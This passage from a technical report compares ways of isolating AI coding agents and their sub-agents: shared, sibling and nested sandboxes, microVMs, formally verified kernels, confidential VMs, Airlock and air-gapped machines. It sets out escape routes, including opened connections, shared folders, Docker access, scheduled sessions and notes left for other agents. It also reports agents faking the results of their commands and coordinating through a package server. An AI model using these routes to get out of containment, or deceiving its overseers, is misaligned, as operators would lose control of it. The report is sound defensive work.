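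Nesting has the same limitation. A sub-agent in an inner VM also needs to install packages, and if each layer passes its connection along, it can send the same requests to the same server from any depth. An extra layer reduces this risk only if it blocks or narrows the connection, which an operator can also do with a single layer.

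## How current agent systems house their sub-agents

Four of the five agent products described here run a sub-agent in the same environment as its parent, and the fifth gives it its own VM. Independent researchers have barely studied this choice, so the makers' documentation is the best evidence of current practice.

### What researchers have studied

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026) reviews 39 papers on what an agent's commands can do once the model has issued them, and sorts them into 17 categories. The two largest categories, with six papers each, are access control and tests of whether agents break or misuse their boundaries. Five papers propose ways to isolate agents, but one of these is mainly about letting a person take over from the agent, and two are about undoing an agent's changes. Two papers cover how agents receive and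 pass on credentials, and one covers limits on outgoing connections. No category covers where sub-agents run or what happens when sandboxes are nested.

Rashidi identifies five gaps:

- No paper tests isolation and access control against the same attacks, so an operator can't tell whether a second sandbox or a narrower permission would do more good.
- Designers don't retest their defences against bypasses that others have found. In one study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands, between 69% and 98.6% were open to bypass, depending on the type of bypass.
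- Two groups of researchers study the same mistake, which is to check something once and then rely on it after it has changed, without citing each other.
- Every access-control design assumes that the person who wrote the rules was honest and made no mistakes.
- No access-control design addresses agents that do harmless things nobody asked for. In one test, Claude Code did this in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't state what was authorised, and in none when it did.

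The assumption about rule-writers is especially doubtful for sub-agents. A parent agent often chooses its child's instructions and tools, so the rule-writer may itself be an agent that the operator doesn't trust.

The evidence for these gaps is indirect because it rests on an absence of papers. Rashidi's search was not exhaustive and may have missed studies of sub-agents' sandboxes.

### How many people use a sandbox

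Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those users, 26 (38%) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never done so. Most of the 35 had never considered it.

The 38% is a weak estimate for users in general. Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and forums at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis therefore expects the true share to be considerably lower. Even if the 68 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 27% to 50%.

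The answer also depends on what people count as a sandbox. Seven of the 35 who had never used one said their coding agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, the share of sandbox users would rise to 33 of 68, or nearly half. But seven of the 26 sandbox users named nono, a tool that shares the host's kernel, though some of them may also have used a VM.

Current and former users complained most about getting network connections to work, setting up the environment again and sharing files with the host. People usually fix the network problem by opening a connection and the file problem by sharing a folder, and agents have left sandboxes by both routes. None of the published questions were about sub-agents.

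### How four systems start a sub-agent

In Claude Code, a sub-agent starts in its parent's working directory and inherits most of its tools, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The parent can start one without being asked. Sub-agents can start their own, up to three layers below the main conversation, but these layers delegate work without adding isolation. By default, up to 20 sub-agents can run at once.

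A developer can give a Claude Code sub-agent its own copy of the code repository, called a worktree, so that two agents don't overwrite each other's edits. Claude Code checks that the sub-agent's shell commands stay inside the worktree, but the worktree is on the same machine as the original, and the separation depends on Claude Code detecting every command that would leave it.

Users have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* described it as confining only shell commands and the programs they started. Those commands could write only to the project folder by default, but could read nearly the whole computer. If the sandbox could not start, Claude Code by default displayed a warning and ran the commands without it. To put everything in a session behind one boundary, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a container or a similar wrapper.

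OpenAI's Codex starts sub-agents only when the user asks for them. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* gives default limits of one layer of sub-agents and six open threads. Sub-agents inherit their parent's sandbox policy. On a developer's computer, that policy typically limits the agent to its workspace and blocks network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Anthropic also sells Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* explains that all the agents in a session share one sandbox, one set of files and one vault of credentials. The agents reach outside services through MCP servers, which are programs that follow the Model Context Protocol standard. A developer can choose these servers separately for each agent defined in advance, so a research agent might have GitHub access that its parent lacks. Qoder,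 another agent developer, also has all the agents in a session share an environment and files.

In Devin, Cognition's coding agent, a coordinating session can divide a large job among several child sessions, each running in its own VM. Devin starts these child sessions without asking unless the user changes a setting. Cognition doesn't say in its description of the feature whether the child sessions also have separate credentials.

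| System | Child's environment | Child's access | Who starts a child | Default limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The parent's, with an optional copy of the repository | Most of the parent's tools | The agent or the user | Three layers, 20 at once |
| Codex | The parent's sandbox policy | The parent's, unless defined otherwise | The user, by asking the agent | One layer, six threads |
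| Claude Managed Agents | The parent's sandbox | Shared vault, with servers chosen for each predefined agent | The agent | One layer, 25 threads |
| Devin | A separate VM | Not specified | The agent or the user | Not specified |

In the first three systems, starting a sub-agent doesn't create a sandbox. Devin is the only one of the four in which an agent routinely triggers a new VM, which a service outside the agent's own VM creates. None of the four nests VMs by default, so flaws in nested virtualization threaten them only if the operator or the agent adds an inner VM, or if their host offers nesting to other tenants.

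### Why a child gets more access than it needs

In both Claude Code and Codex, a sub-agent inherits from its parent whatever its own definition doesn't specify. Its access therefore stays broad unless a developer does extra work to narrow it. Inheritance is convenient because a sub-agent that lacks a tool or password it needs fails halfway through its task, and someone has to work out why.

Sometimes a developer can't narrow a child's access. In Claude Managed Agents, a parent can define a new child during a session, and that child gets the same servers as the session's main agent. This feature is on by default, and the only way to prevent the child from getting those servers is to turn it off. In Codex, if the user loosens the parent's restrictions during a session, new children get the looser settings even if their own definitions are stricter. Similarly, according to Anthropic's documentation,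 if a parent in Claude Code runs without permission prompts, so do its children, whatever their definitions specify.

Access can also spread from child to parent. When a Claude Code sub-agent working in the background asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant covers every agent in that session, even if the user meant to approve only one action by that sub-agent.

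A list of tools can also look more restrictive than it is. One of Anthropic's examples is a research sub-agent that is allowed to search files, read them and run shell commands. Anthropic states that this sub-agent can't edit or write files because it lacks the tools for that. But shell commands can do both, so the restriction holds only if the session's permission rules or sandbox also enforce it.

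A child may keep access that it needed only briefly. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that addresses this "lingering authority" by giving an agent a temporary permission for each subtask and withdrawing it when the subtask ends. None of the four products' documentation describes withdrawing permissions this way.

A sub-agent with narrow permissions can still influence its parent through the report it sends back. If the sub-agent has read a malicious web page, it can put instructions in that report, and the parent, which has more access, might carry them out. The parent would then be a confused deputy, like the package server in OpenAI's incident. Claude Code labels each report as a sub-agent's words and flags text that imitates its own system messages. Anthropic warns that this is no substitute for limiting what the sub-agent can access.

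### Counting walls and credentials

The next table compares the three ways of housing a sub-agent. A "wall" is a VM boundary that an agent would have to break. We assume that the parent runs the inner sandbox as a VM.

| | Shared sandbox | Sibling sandboxes | Inner sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls between child and parent | None | One, since a child that reaches the host can open the parent's VM | One, which stops the child but not the parent |
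| Walls between child and host | One | One | Two |
| Resources shared with the parent | Kernel, files, network connection and any credentials in the sandbox | The physical machine, and any services both can reach | The parent's VM, including its network connection |
| Who controls the middle layer | There is none | There is none, but the operator's service creates both VMs | The parent |

Suppose a parent agent has ten sub-agents working on a software project. The parent and one sub-agent need a token, a kind of password, to upload code. The other nine only run tests.

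| | Shared sandbox | Sibling sandboxes | Inner sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMs | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Other agents a hijacked child can take over without breaking a wall | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Other agents a hijacked parent can take over without breaking a wall | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Agents that can read the token if every environment gets a copy | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Agents that can read the token if only those that need it get a copy | 11 | 2 | 2 |

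In the shared sandbox, all eleven agents can read the token however carefully the operator writes their instructions, because they share the same files and often have administrator rights. The other arrangements can cut that number to two, but they don't do so automatically. If the operator copies the same settings into eleven VMs, all eleven agents still have the token.

Sibling and inner sandboxes use the same number of VMs but protect different things. A hijacked child that escapes its inner VM controls the parent and can open the other nine inner VMs, but it must also escape the outer VM to reach the host. A hijacked child in a sibling VM needs only one escape to reach the host and everything on it. The outer VM's extra protection is the main argument for inner sandboxes. Their drawbacks are that the parent can read any credential given to its children and that nesting may weaken the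 outer VM's isolation.

These counts cover only attacks on the isolation boundaries. In all three arrangements, the parent writes the children's instructions, so a hijacked parent can tell a child that holds the token to misuse it.

The token can be kept outside all of the VMs. A deployment guide from Anthropic recommends running a proxy, a program that relays requests, outside the agent's sandbox. The agent sends its request without the token, and the proxy adds it before forwarding the request. SideKernel does the same for Claude's login details. No agent can then read the token, so none can copy it and use it elsewhere.

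Agents can still use the token through the proxy. In a shared sandbox, all eleven agents' requests come from the same VM, so the proxy can't reliably tell which agent sent a given request. Sibling VMs have separate connections, so the proxy can accept uploads from two of them and refuse uploads from the other nine. With inner sandboxes, every child's traffic passes through the parent's VM, so the proxy has to rely on the parent to identify which agent sent each request.

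### Permission to create sandboxes

Creating a sandbox includes deciding which folders it shares with the host, which servers it can contact and which credentials it holds. An agent that can make these decisions freely can create a sandbox with more access than its own sandbox has and work from there, without needing to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor.

Docker's control service is the clearest example, because it creates containers for any program that can send it requests. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed agent connect to this service effectively gives the agent access to the host. Operators have a reason to allow the connection anyway, since programmers often use Docker and it doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests running Docker commands outside the sandbox instead, which leaves the permission system as the main protection for those commands.

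Running one sandbox inside another can weaken the inner one. On Linux, Claude Code has a mode that lets its sandbox run inside an unprivileged Docker container. Anthropic states that this mode considerably weakens security and should be used only when something else provides the isolation. An operator who counts the container and the sandbox as two full layers therefore overestimates the protection.

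Devin's agents can start new VMs through a standard Cognition feature, so they don't need to reach a service like Docker's. Ordinary members of an organisation have permission to use this feature by default, and so do the sessions they start. Those sessions can also schedule future sessions, so a hijacked session could arrange for another to start after the first was shut down. They can edit the organisation's shared notes too. If later sessions read those notes, agents in separate VMs can leave messages for one another, much as OpenAI's agents did on the package server. Administrators can remove these permissions, and users can choose to approve each batch of child sessions before it starts.

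The other products' limits on sub-agents help a little. OpenAI recommends keeping Codex to one layer mainly because deeper delegation costs more and is less predictable, but the limit also restricts how many agents a hijacked parent can start. Claude Code limits how many sub-agents run at once, with some exceptions, but not how many a session can start in total.

A safer service would leave the agent very little to decide. The agent could choose a sandbox from a short list of templates, while the service set the network rules, chose the credentials and limited the number of sandboxes. An agent could still attack the service, but it would control much less of the input if its request contained only a template's name than if it described a whole machine.

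### The case for siblings, and what they cost

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to use separate environments for workloads that must not share data, because code written by an agent can reach whatever files, credentials and network its environment offers. By that standard, a sub-agent that shouldn't see its parent's data needs its own sandbox. Sibling sandboxes, which an outside service creates beside the parent's sandbox rather than inside it, provide this separation, and the operator rather than the parent controls each child's credentials and connections. They also avoid the weaknesses that nesting adds to the host's hypervisor and to its defences against processor leaks.

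Starting the VMs takes little memory or time. Anthropic puts Firecracker's memory overhead at less than 5 mebibytes per VM, so the VMs for ten children add less than 50, not counting the memory their own systems and programs use. Firecracker's short start-up time hardly matters in a task that lasts minutes.

Preparing a separate VM for each sub-agent takes more computing time than preparing one shared sandbox. If installing a project's packages takes three minutes, a shared sandbox needs only those three minutes, because the parent installs them once. Ten sub-agents in new VMs use thirty minutes of computing time, though they can all be ready in three minutes if they install in parallel. Starting each VM from a saved copy of a prepared one avoids most of this work, but someone has to keep the copy up to date and make sure it contains no credentials. The sub-agents also work on separate copies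 of the code, so the parent has to combine their changes and resolve conflicts.

The delay also depends on where the harness runs. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* points out that when the harness is inside the container, the model can't start generating output until the container has started. Claude Managed Agents keeps the harness outside. A service built this way could put off creating a child's VM until the child needed to run a command, and a child that only summarised text would never need one.

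Building the service that creates and manages VMs can take far more work than running the VMs. Cognition (2026) reports that its own service took more than nine months of dedicated engineering and can handle thousands of VMs at once. Cognition has an incentive to make the work sound hard, since it sells the finished product to companies that might otherwise build their own. A company with a few dozen agents could use a simpler system, or rent sandboxes and trust the provider's service instead.

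A sub-agent benefits most from its own VM when it reads untrusted web pages for a parent that holds valuable credentials, because it is more likely than its parent to be hijacked and needs almost none of its parent's access. A separate VM would add little protection for a sub-agent that searches the parent's files for code, since it has to see those files anyway.

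## Designs meant to give stronger isolation, and the evidence for them

A separate VM for each sub-agent helps only if the boundary around each VM holds, and the boundaries of ordinary VMs have failed. Engineers have tried to build stronger ones by exposing less code, proving the code correct, encrypting memory, or not sharing machines at all. Some of these designs have been used for years and some have mathematical proofs, but the published figures for the newest design aimed at agents cover its speed and not its resistance to attack.

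### Exposing less code

Firecracker consists of about 50,000 lines of Rust, according to *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of AWS's paper on the design. The Firecracker project lists only five simulated devices. An attacker who takes over the Firecracker process still faces two barriers. The first is a small program called the jailer, which does the setup that requires administrator rights, gives up those rights and then starts Firecracker as an ordinary process. Jain (2020), in *Study of Firecracker MicroVM*, describes the second, a filter that limits which system calls the process can make to the host. Firecracker loads the filter just before the guest's code starts.

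gVisor divides the work differently. Its substitute kernel, called the Sentry, supported 260 system calls in a version from January 2021, according to *G-Fuzz* (2024). When the container needs a file from the host, the Sentry has to ask a separate process, the Gofer, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry still can't open host files directly. gVisor also has its own network code.

Prasakis gives the simplest argument for microVMs, which is that the agent deals only with the guest's kernel and so can't reach the host's. In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) measured how much of the host's kernel runs. They ran the same four workloads (calculation, networking, memory and file writing) on plain Linux, an ordinary container, gVisor and Firecracker for ten minutes each, and recorded which of the host kernel's 806,318 lines ran at least once.

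| | Plain Linux | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel lines run | 63,163 | 90,595 | 91,161 | 77,392 |
| Host system calls allowed, of about 350 | All | All but 44 | 53 | 36 |
| Network round trip, microseconds | 146 | 149 | 319 | 371 |

Firecracker and gVisor both ran more of the host's kernel code than a program with no isolation. Firecracker needs KVM, which a program without isolation doesn't use, and much of its other extra code consists of additional checks inside functions that plain Linux also uses. gVisor handles most system calls itself but still depends on the host for memory, files and the final handling of network packets, so it ran slightly more of the kernel than a container did.

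These counts make the sandboxes look worse than they are, because they give the same weight to code that a guest can influence and code that runs once at start-up. In the memory test, the container triggered the kernel's memory-mapping function more than a million times, compared with 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 for Firecracker. Firecracker's calls were for its own housekeeping, not for requests from the guest. A hostile program in a container can also choose the exact arguments of hundreds of system calls, while one in a microVM has to work through whatever Firecracker passes on.

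Still, the measurement by Anjali and colleagues refutes the claim that a guest can't reach the host's kernel. Firecracker leaves most network processing to the guest, but the host has to forward the guest's packets. The PwnEscape flaw, which let a guest read host memory on Vercel's live service, was in the host's networking code. Anjali and colleagues call their results only a hint about security. Their workloads were harmless, the software dates from early 2020, and they left out QEMU, so an operator can't use the study to judge how much a microVM improves on an ordinary VM.

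*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five current products on one server. It counted the different kinds of system call each product's isolation software made to the host during a data-processing job, and collected the flaws published in the two years to May 2026.

| Product | Built on | Kinds of host call used | Calls its filter allows | Published flaws | Of which could cross to the host |
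|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor, a microVM program | 8 | Not measured | 2 | 1 |
| E2B | Firecracker | 13 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Microsandbox | libkrun, a microVM program | 25 | No filter | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | Its own substitute kernel | 41 | 84 | 3 | 0 |
| Daytona | runc, ordinary containers | 62 | No filter | 4 | 4 |

Since 2020, the number of system calls allowed by Firecracker's filter has grown from 36 to 55, and the number allowed by gVisor's from 53 to 84, although the two studies may not have counted in the same way. The table also shows that not every microVM product filters system calls. E2B puts a filter on every thread of its Firecracker process, while Microsandbox has no filter on any of its 16 threads, so an attacker who took over its microVM program could make any system call.

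libkrun's flaw count of zero probably means that few people have looked, since its developers run no automated search for flaws and no academic team has studied it, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to rank it. gVisor's record is more informative, because its developers fuzz it continuously and it still had no flaw of the kind that lets code out. None of the three microVM programs had a continuous public fuzzer. All five products also depend on the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 published flaws over the same period. A flaw in the host's kernel can threaten a microVM even when the microVM program has no flaw of its own, as PwnEscape showed within months of Andronchik and Lokhmakov predicting otherwise.

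Default settings undid some of the benefit of good designs. Arrakis made nested virtualization available to ordinary programs in its guests, which exposes the part of KVM with the worst recent record. Daytona ran its containers in a privileged mode that turned off most of the kernel's usual restrictions. Arrakis and self-hosted E2B also relied on old copies of the software that isolates the guest. Arrakis's copy was more than 15 months old, and the default copy for self-hosted E2B was 399 days old.

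A separate kernel also has the smaller advantage of revealing less about the host. In 28 checks for information that identifies the host, such as its processor model or disk serial numbers, E2B and Microsandbox leaked nothing, gVisor leaked two items and Daytona leaked ten. An agent planning an escape has to work out what it is running on, so hiding this information may slow it down. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* points out that gVisor also doesn't necessarily make private copies of files that come from the host, so containers that use the same file can leak information through the host's cached copy.

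### What memory-safe languages prevent

Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun are written in Rust, and gVisor in Go. Both languages rule out most of the use-after-free errors and buffer overflows behind escapes from QEMU and KVM. But in May 2026, Cloud Hypervisor's developers disclosed a use-after-free in its simulated disk and warned that it could lead to a full escape. It was the second serious memory error in a Rust hypervisor in about six weeks, after Firecracker's out-of-bounds write in April. A hypervisor has to share memory with its guest and with the host's kernel, and a compiler can't check what either of them does with it.

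Programming languages do not prevent mistakes in logic. Another Firecracker flaw from 2026 was in the jailer, the program meant to limit the damage from an escape. A misleading file link could make the jailer overwrite files on the host.

No experiment has measured how much Rust helps. That would require two similar hypervisors written in different languages and attackers of equal skill. The comparison with QEMU can't separate the effect of the language from that of the number of devices. Firecracker's developers say it powers more than 15 trillion function calls a month, but hardly any of those are escape attempts, so the figure is better evidence of reliability than of security.

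### Machine-checked proofs: seL4

Testing can show that particular attacks fail, but a proof can cover every possible input, which matters more against an agent that keeps inventing new attacks.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, meaning a kernel that does only the minimum and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. In 2009, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues published a proof that its C code can do only what a mathematical description of the kernel's intended behavior allows. A computer program checked each step. If the proof's assumptions hold, the code has no buffer overflows, use-after-free errors or crashes.

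A kernel that matches its description could still let guests interfere with each other if the description allowed it. Later proofs, published in 2011 and 2013, establish that a program can change only what its permissions allow, and that it can learn nothing about another program unless the configuration provides a channel. The 2013 result covers what Lampson called storage channels, as far as the kernel controls them.

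The proof of seL4 covers about 8,700 lines of C, roughly 1% of the size of the Linux kernel that Anjali and colleagues measured. It took around 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, including the development of tools. At that rate, one person would need more than a century to prove Firecracker's 50,000 lines correct, and that proof would not cover KVM or the host's kernel. Testing and ordinary use had found 16 defects in seL4's code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

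seL4 can run virtual machines. Each guest gets its own device-simulation program, which has no special privileges and needs no proof, because it holds only the resources its guest already has. QEMU's developers aim for the same arrangement but haven't fully reached it.

The assumptions are where an attacker would look:

- **Hardware.** The proof takes the processor's behaviour as given. After the Meltdown processor flaw became public in 2018, seL4's developers had to change the version for Intel processors, although nothing was wrong with the proof.
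- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof excludes it, so caches and branch predictors can still leak.
- **Devices.** A network card or disk controller that writes directly to memory can bypass the kernel. The operator has to turn off such access or trust separate hardware that restricts it.
- **Unproved code.** The 2009 proof left out start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language, and covered a single processor core.
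- **Configuration.** The kernel faithfully enforces whatever permissions it receives. If the operator gives two agents a shared folder, the proof guarantees that both can use it.

The available proofs also differ between processors and settings, so an operator who wants to run guests has to check which proofs cover the version that supports guests.

seL4 has had one well-known trial by attackers. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, professional hackers received full control of a Linux guest on an unmanned helicopter's mission computer. They could crash that guest but couldn't get out of it. The trial was small and predates today's AI models. It also had the unusual advantage that the system had a fixed, simple job, whereas a coding agent's sandbox needs a network, a file system and a stream of new software.

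### Machine-checked proofs: SeKVM

Few cloud companies would replace Linux with a microkernel, so SeKVM, from Columbia University, keeps Linux and KVM but takes away their control over guests' memory. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes splitting KVM into a core of about 3,800 lines and everything else, including the host's Linux kernel. The core runs at the processor's highest privilege level, records which guest owns each page of memory, and refuses any request that would give a page to anything other than its owner.

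The team proved that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of each guest's data even if an attacker has taken over everything outside it. Performance stayed close to that of unmodified KVM.

An agent in a SeKVM guest could still use a flaw in QEMU or Linux to take over the host's ordinary software. It could then stop other guests, use the host's network connection and read the host's own files. The proof guarantees only that the agent couldn't read or change the other guests' memory. Data that those guests send to a disk or network passes through unproved code, so they have to encrypt it first. Like seL4's proof, SeKVM's doesn't cover side channels.

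SeKVM's core takes over the tracking of guests' memory, which went wrong in all five serious nesting flaws. But the 2021 proof covers only ordinary guests. Extending it to nested guests would require proving that the merged memory tables are correct, and KVM's developers have found those tables the hardest part to get right.

### Confidential VMs point the other way

A confidential VM encrypts the guest's memory. This protects a customer from the cloud company but does nothing by itself to protect the host from an untrusted agent in the guest, though people sometimes propose it for that purpose because it sounds like a stronger VM. The host still simulates the guest's disk and network card, and a flaw in that code is as dangerous as before.

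It can even make containment harder. Some operators watch an agent from outside by inspecting its VM's memory, and encryption prevents this.

Confidential VMs are more useful for protecting the other guests on the machine than for running the agent. An agent that escapes to the host would find those guests' memory encrypted. This is much the same guarantee as SeKVM's, but it depends on the processor maker's hardware and firmware instead of a published proof.

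Three attacks in 2025 showed the limits of that hardware. In each, the attacker needed physical access to the machine to insert a device between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Researchers | Systems affected | Cost of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham and others | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue University | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
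| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and others | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

SEV-SNP and TDX are AMD's and Intel's technologies for confidential VMs, and SGX protects single programs in a similar way. Intel and AMD replied that their products don't claim to resist physical attacks. That is accurate, but many customers buy them because they don't want to trust the people who run the data centre, who have physical access.

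An agent inside a guest can't plug in a device, so these attacks hardly affect its chance of escaping. They matter more for attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about what software it is running so that a remote user can check it. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted signing keys. Someone with such a key could present an ordinary, readable machine as a protected one, and the user couldn't tell. The SKYFALL attack read data from AMD's confidential VMs without physical access.

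### Airlock: a partner VM for each agent

Airlock, presented by Abdollahi and colleagues in November 2026, uses confidential VMs to control an agent's access to files and the network. It pairs each agent's VM with a partner VM, and both are confidential. The agent's VM has no disk or network connection of its own, so it must send every file and connection request to the partner, which checks the request against the operator's rules, carries it out and records it. The partner also acts as the agent's credential proxy, adding the real passwords to approved requests.

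Vercel already does something similar without encryption. According to Vercel, its firewall runs on the host, outside the microVM, where it checks outgoing connections and can add credentials that never enter the sandbox. An agent that escapes to the host could switch that firewall off. Airlock is meant to withstand such an escape. Firmware beneath the host's hypervisor allows the agent's VM to share memory only with its partner VM. The host can stop both VMs but can't read or change the traffic between them.

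This arrangement also provides some containment, which a confidential VM alone doesn't. The agent's VM shares no memory with the host, so the host's software no longer processes its disk and network requests. Some exposure remains because the host still simulates a few of the settings through which the VM finds its devices.

The threat model is pessimistic. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent has already broken out of its container and controls its VM's kernel, and that the host may be helping it. They work out what remains in each case:

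| What the attacker controls | What still holds | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's VM | File and network rules, real passwords, the log | Limits enforced inside that VM |
| The host's system software as well | The same | Any guarantee that the VMs keep running |
| The partner VM as well | Log entries already stored elsewhere | Rules, passwords and later log entries |
| The hardware or firmware | Nothing guaranteed | Everything above |

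The log survives because the partner sends its entries to an outside service that only accepts additions. Each new encrypted web connection waits until its entry is stored. An attacker who takes over the partner can therefore hide at most the last few seconds of file accesses, address lookups and unencrypted web requests. Such a log could have helped OpenAI's investigators, since agents there were faking the results of their own commands.

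Airlock slows typical work modestly. The team ran twelve agent tasks six times each, with and without Airlock. The average task took 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, an increase of 7%, and the log added about 4% more. Time spent on the local system rose by a third, but most of each task was spent waiting for the language model. Most file operations slowed by 14% or less. Programs that save each small write to disk immediately, as databases do, had 35% less throughput. Large transfers between the agent's side and the supervising program ran at less than half their former speed.

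These are estimates because Airlock needs a feature of Arm processors that no commercial chip offered when the team did the work. The team tested the functions in an emulator and the speed on a cheap circuit board that imitates the feature in software. Nobody has reported attacking Airlock, so the case for its security rests on its design. The public record of escapes shows a weak point in that case. The partner VM runs Linux and simulates a file system and a connection for a hostile guest, and flaws in that kind of code let guests out of QEMU and VMware. The team added about 12,600 lines of its own, and a mistake in certain lines would give the agent the partner's passwords. An attacker would at least be in a second VM instead of on the host.

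Airlock's guarantees also exclude the misuse of approved services, and a package server would be one. If OpenAI had used Airlock with Artifactory on the approved list, the agents could have posted to the same message board, and the log would have recorded the posts. Airlock also does not separate a parent from its sub-agents unless the operator gives each agent its own pair of VMs.

Other processors would need different arrangements. For AMD's and Intel's, the team suggests using built-in processor features to run the supervisor and the agent at different levels of a nested VM. This nesting would be unusual because the inner guest would have less power and the operator's software would control the layer above it.

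### Separate machines and cut networks

The oldest design gives each agent its own computer. It is the only one of these designs that removes every processor leak between agents, including leaks nobody has found yet. Physical separation also shares no code with a hypervisor, so in the terms of the beta-factor model the two have almost no common cause of failure. An operator can use both by running each agent in a VM on its own machine.

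Keeping the VM also helps protect the machine's firmware. An agent with administrator rights on a bare machine can try to alter the firmware, and the change may outlast a complete reinstallation. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a physical server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware of its management chip and returned the server. When Eclypsium got it back, the change was still there. IBM responded by resetting the firmware between customers.

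Separate computers on one network can still attack each other or leave messages on a shared server, which is how OpenAI's agents organised themselves. Cutting the network closes those paths, but the model that directs an agent usually runs elsewhere, on expensive hardware. The operator must either move the model inside the isolated network or leave one connection open, in which case the program at the other end becomes the target. A data diode, a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, can deliver software packages but can't carry the two-way exchange between an agent and its model.

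Isolated computers can still leak data. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have sent data between unconnected machines by radio, sound and light. In their BitWhisper experiment of 2015, two computers side by side exchanged up to 8 bits an hour, each heating up to send and reading its own temperature sensors to receive. At that rate, a 32-byte key would take 32 hours. The method works only if the sender already has a cooperating program on the other machine, and moving the two machines apart is a simple remedy.

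The larger weakness is that people can carry malware onto isolated computers. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, reached isolated computers at an Iranian uranium plant on USB drives. An isolated agent's work also has to leave somehow, so Lampson's legitimate channel stays open. But removing the network makes that channel narrower and easier to check, because everything passes through one place.

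The cost depends on how finely the operator separates agents. Firecracker's developers advertise thousands of microVMs on a single server, but a coding agent needs more memory than most of those guests. If each agent needs 8 gigabytes and a server has 256, the server can hold about 30 agents, so giving each its own server would multiply the number of servers by about 30. Small computers would cost less. The Airlock team ran its agent tasks on a low-cost board with 3 gigabytes of memory set aside for them, which suggests that light work doesn't need a server, though compiling a large program might. Agents that are allowed to communicate with each other can share a machine, which also reduces the number of servers.

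Isolation also creates ongoing work that is easy to overlook, because someone has to bring in every package and security update by hand. If that delays patches, the operator has reduced one risk but added another, since vulnerabilities stay unfixed for longer.

### The designs against the three promises

In the table, "proved" means that a computer has checked a proof that holds under the assumptions given for that design. "Tested" means that someone has attacked the design or measured it for leaks, whatever the result. "Assumed" means that the guarantee is supported by an argument from the design.

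| Design | The guest cannot change the host | The guest cannot read other guests | The guest communicates only through permitted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Tested: one AI agent failed, but a host kernel flaw allowed an escape in the laboratory | Tested: a guest read host memory on a live service before the fix | Left to the operator's firewall. Tested at Vercel, with bypasses found |
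| gVisor | Tested: fuzzed continuously, with no published escape flaw in the two years to May 2026 | Tested: leaks through shared files | Left to the operator |
| seL4 | Proved for certain versions, and tested once by hired attackers | Proved, except through timing | Proved for channels the kernel controls, except timing |
| SeKVM | Proved only for its small core, not for the host's Linux | Proved, except through side channels | Not covered |
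| Confidential VMs for the other guests | Not covered | Tested: broken with physical access, and by SKYFALL without it | Not covered |
| Airlock | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed, with timing and misuse of approved services excluded |
| One machine per agent, no network | Assumed: the agent may still alter its own machine's firmware | Assumed, since no hardware is shared | Tested: very slow leaks in laboratories, and malware carried in by people |
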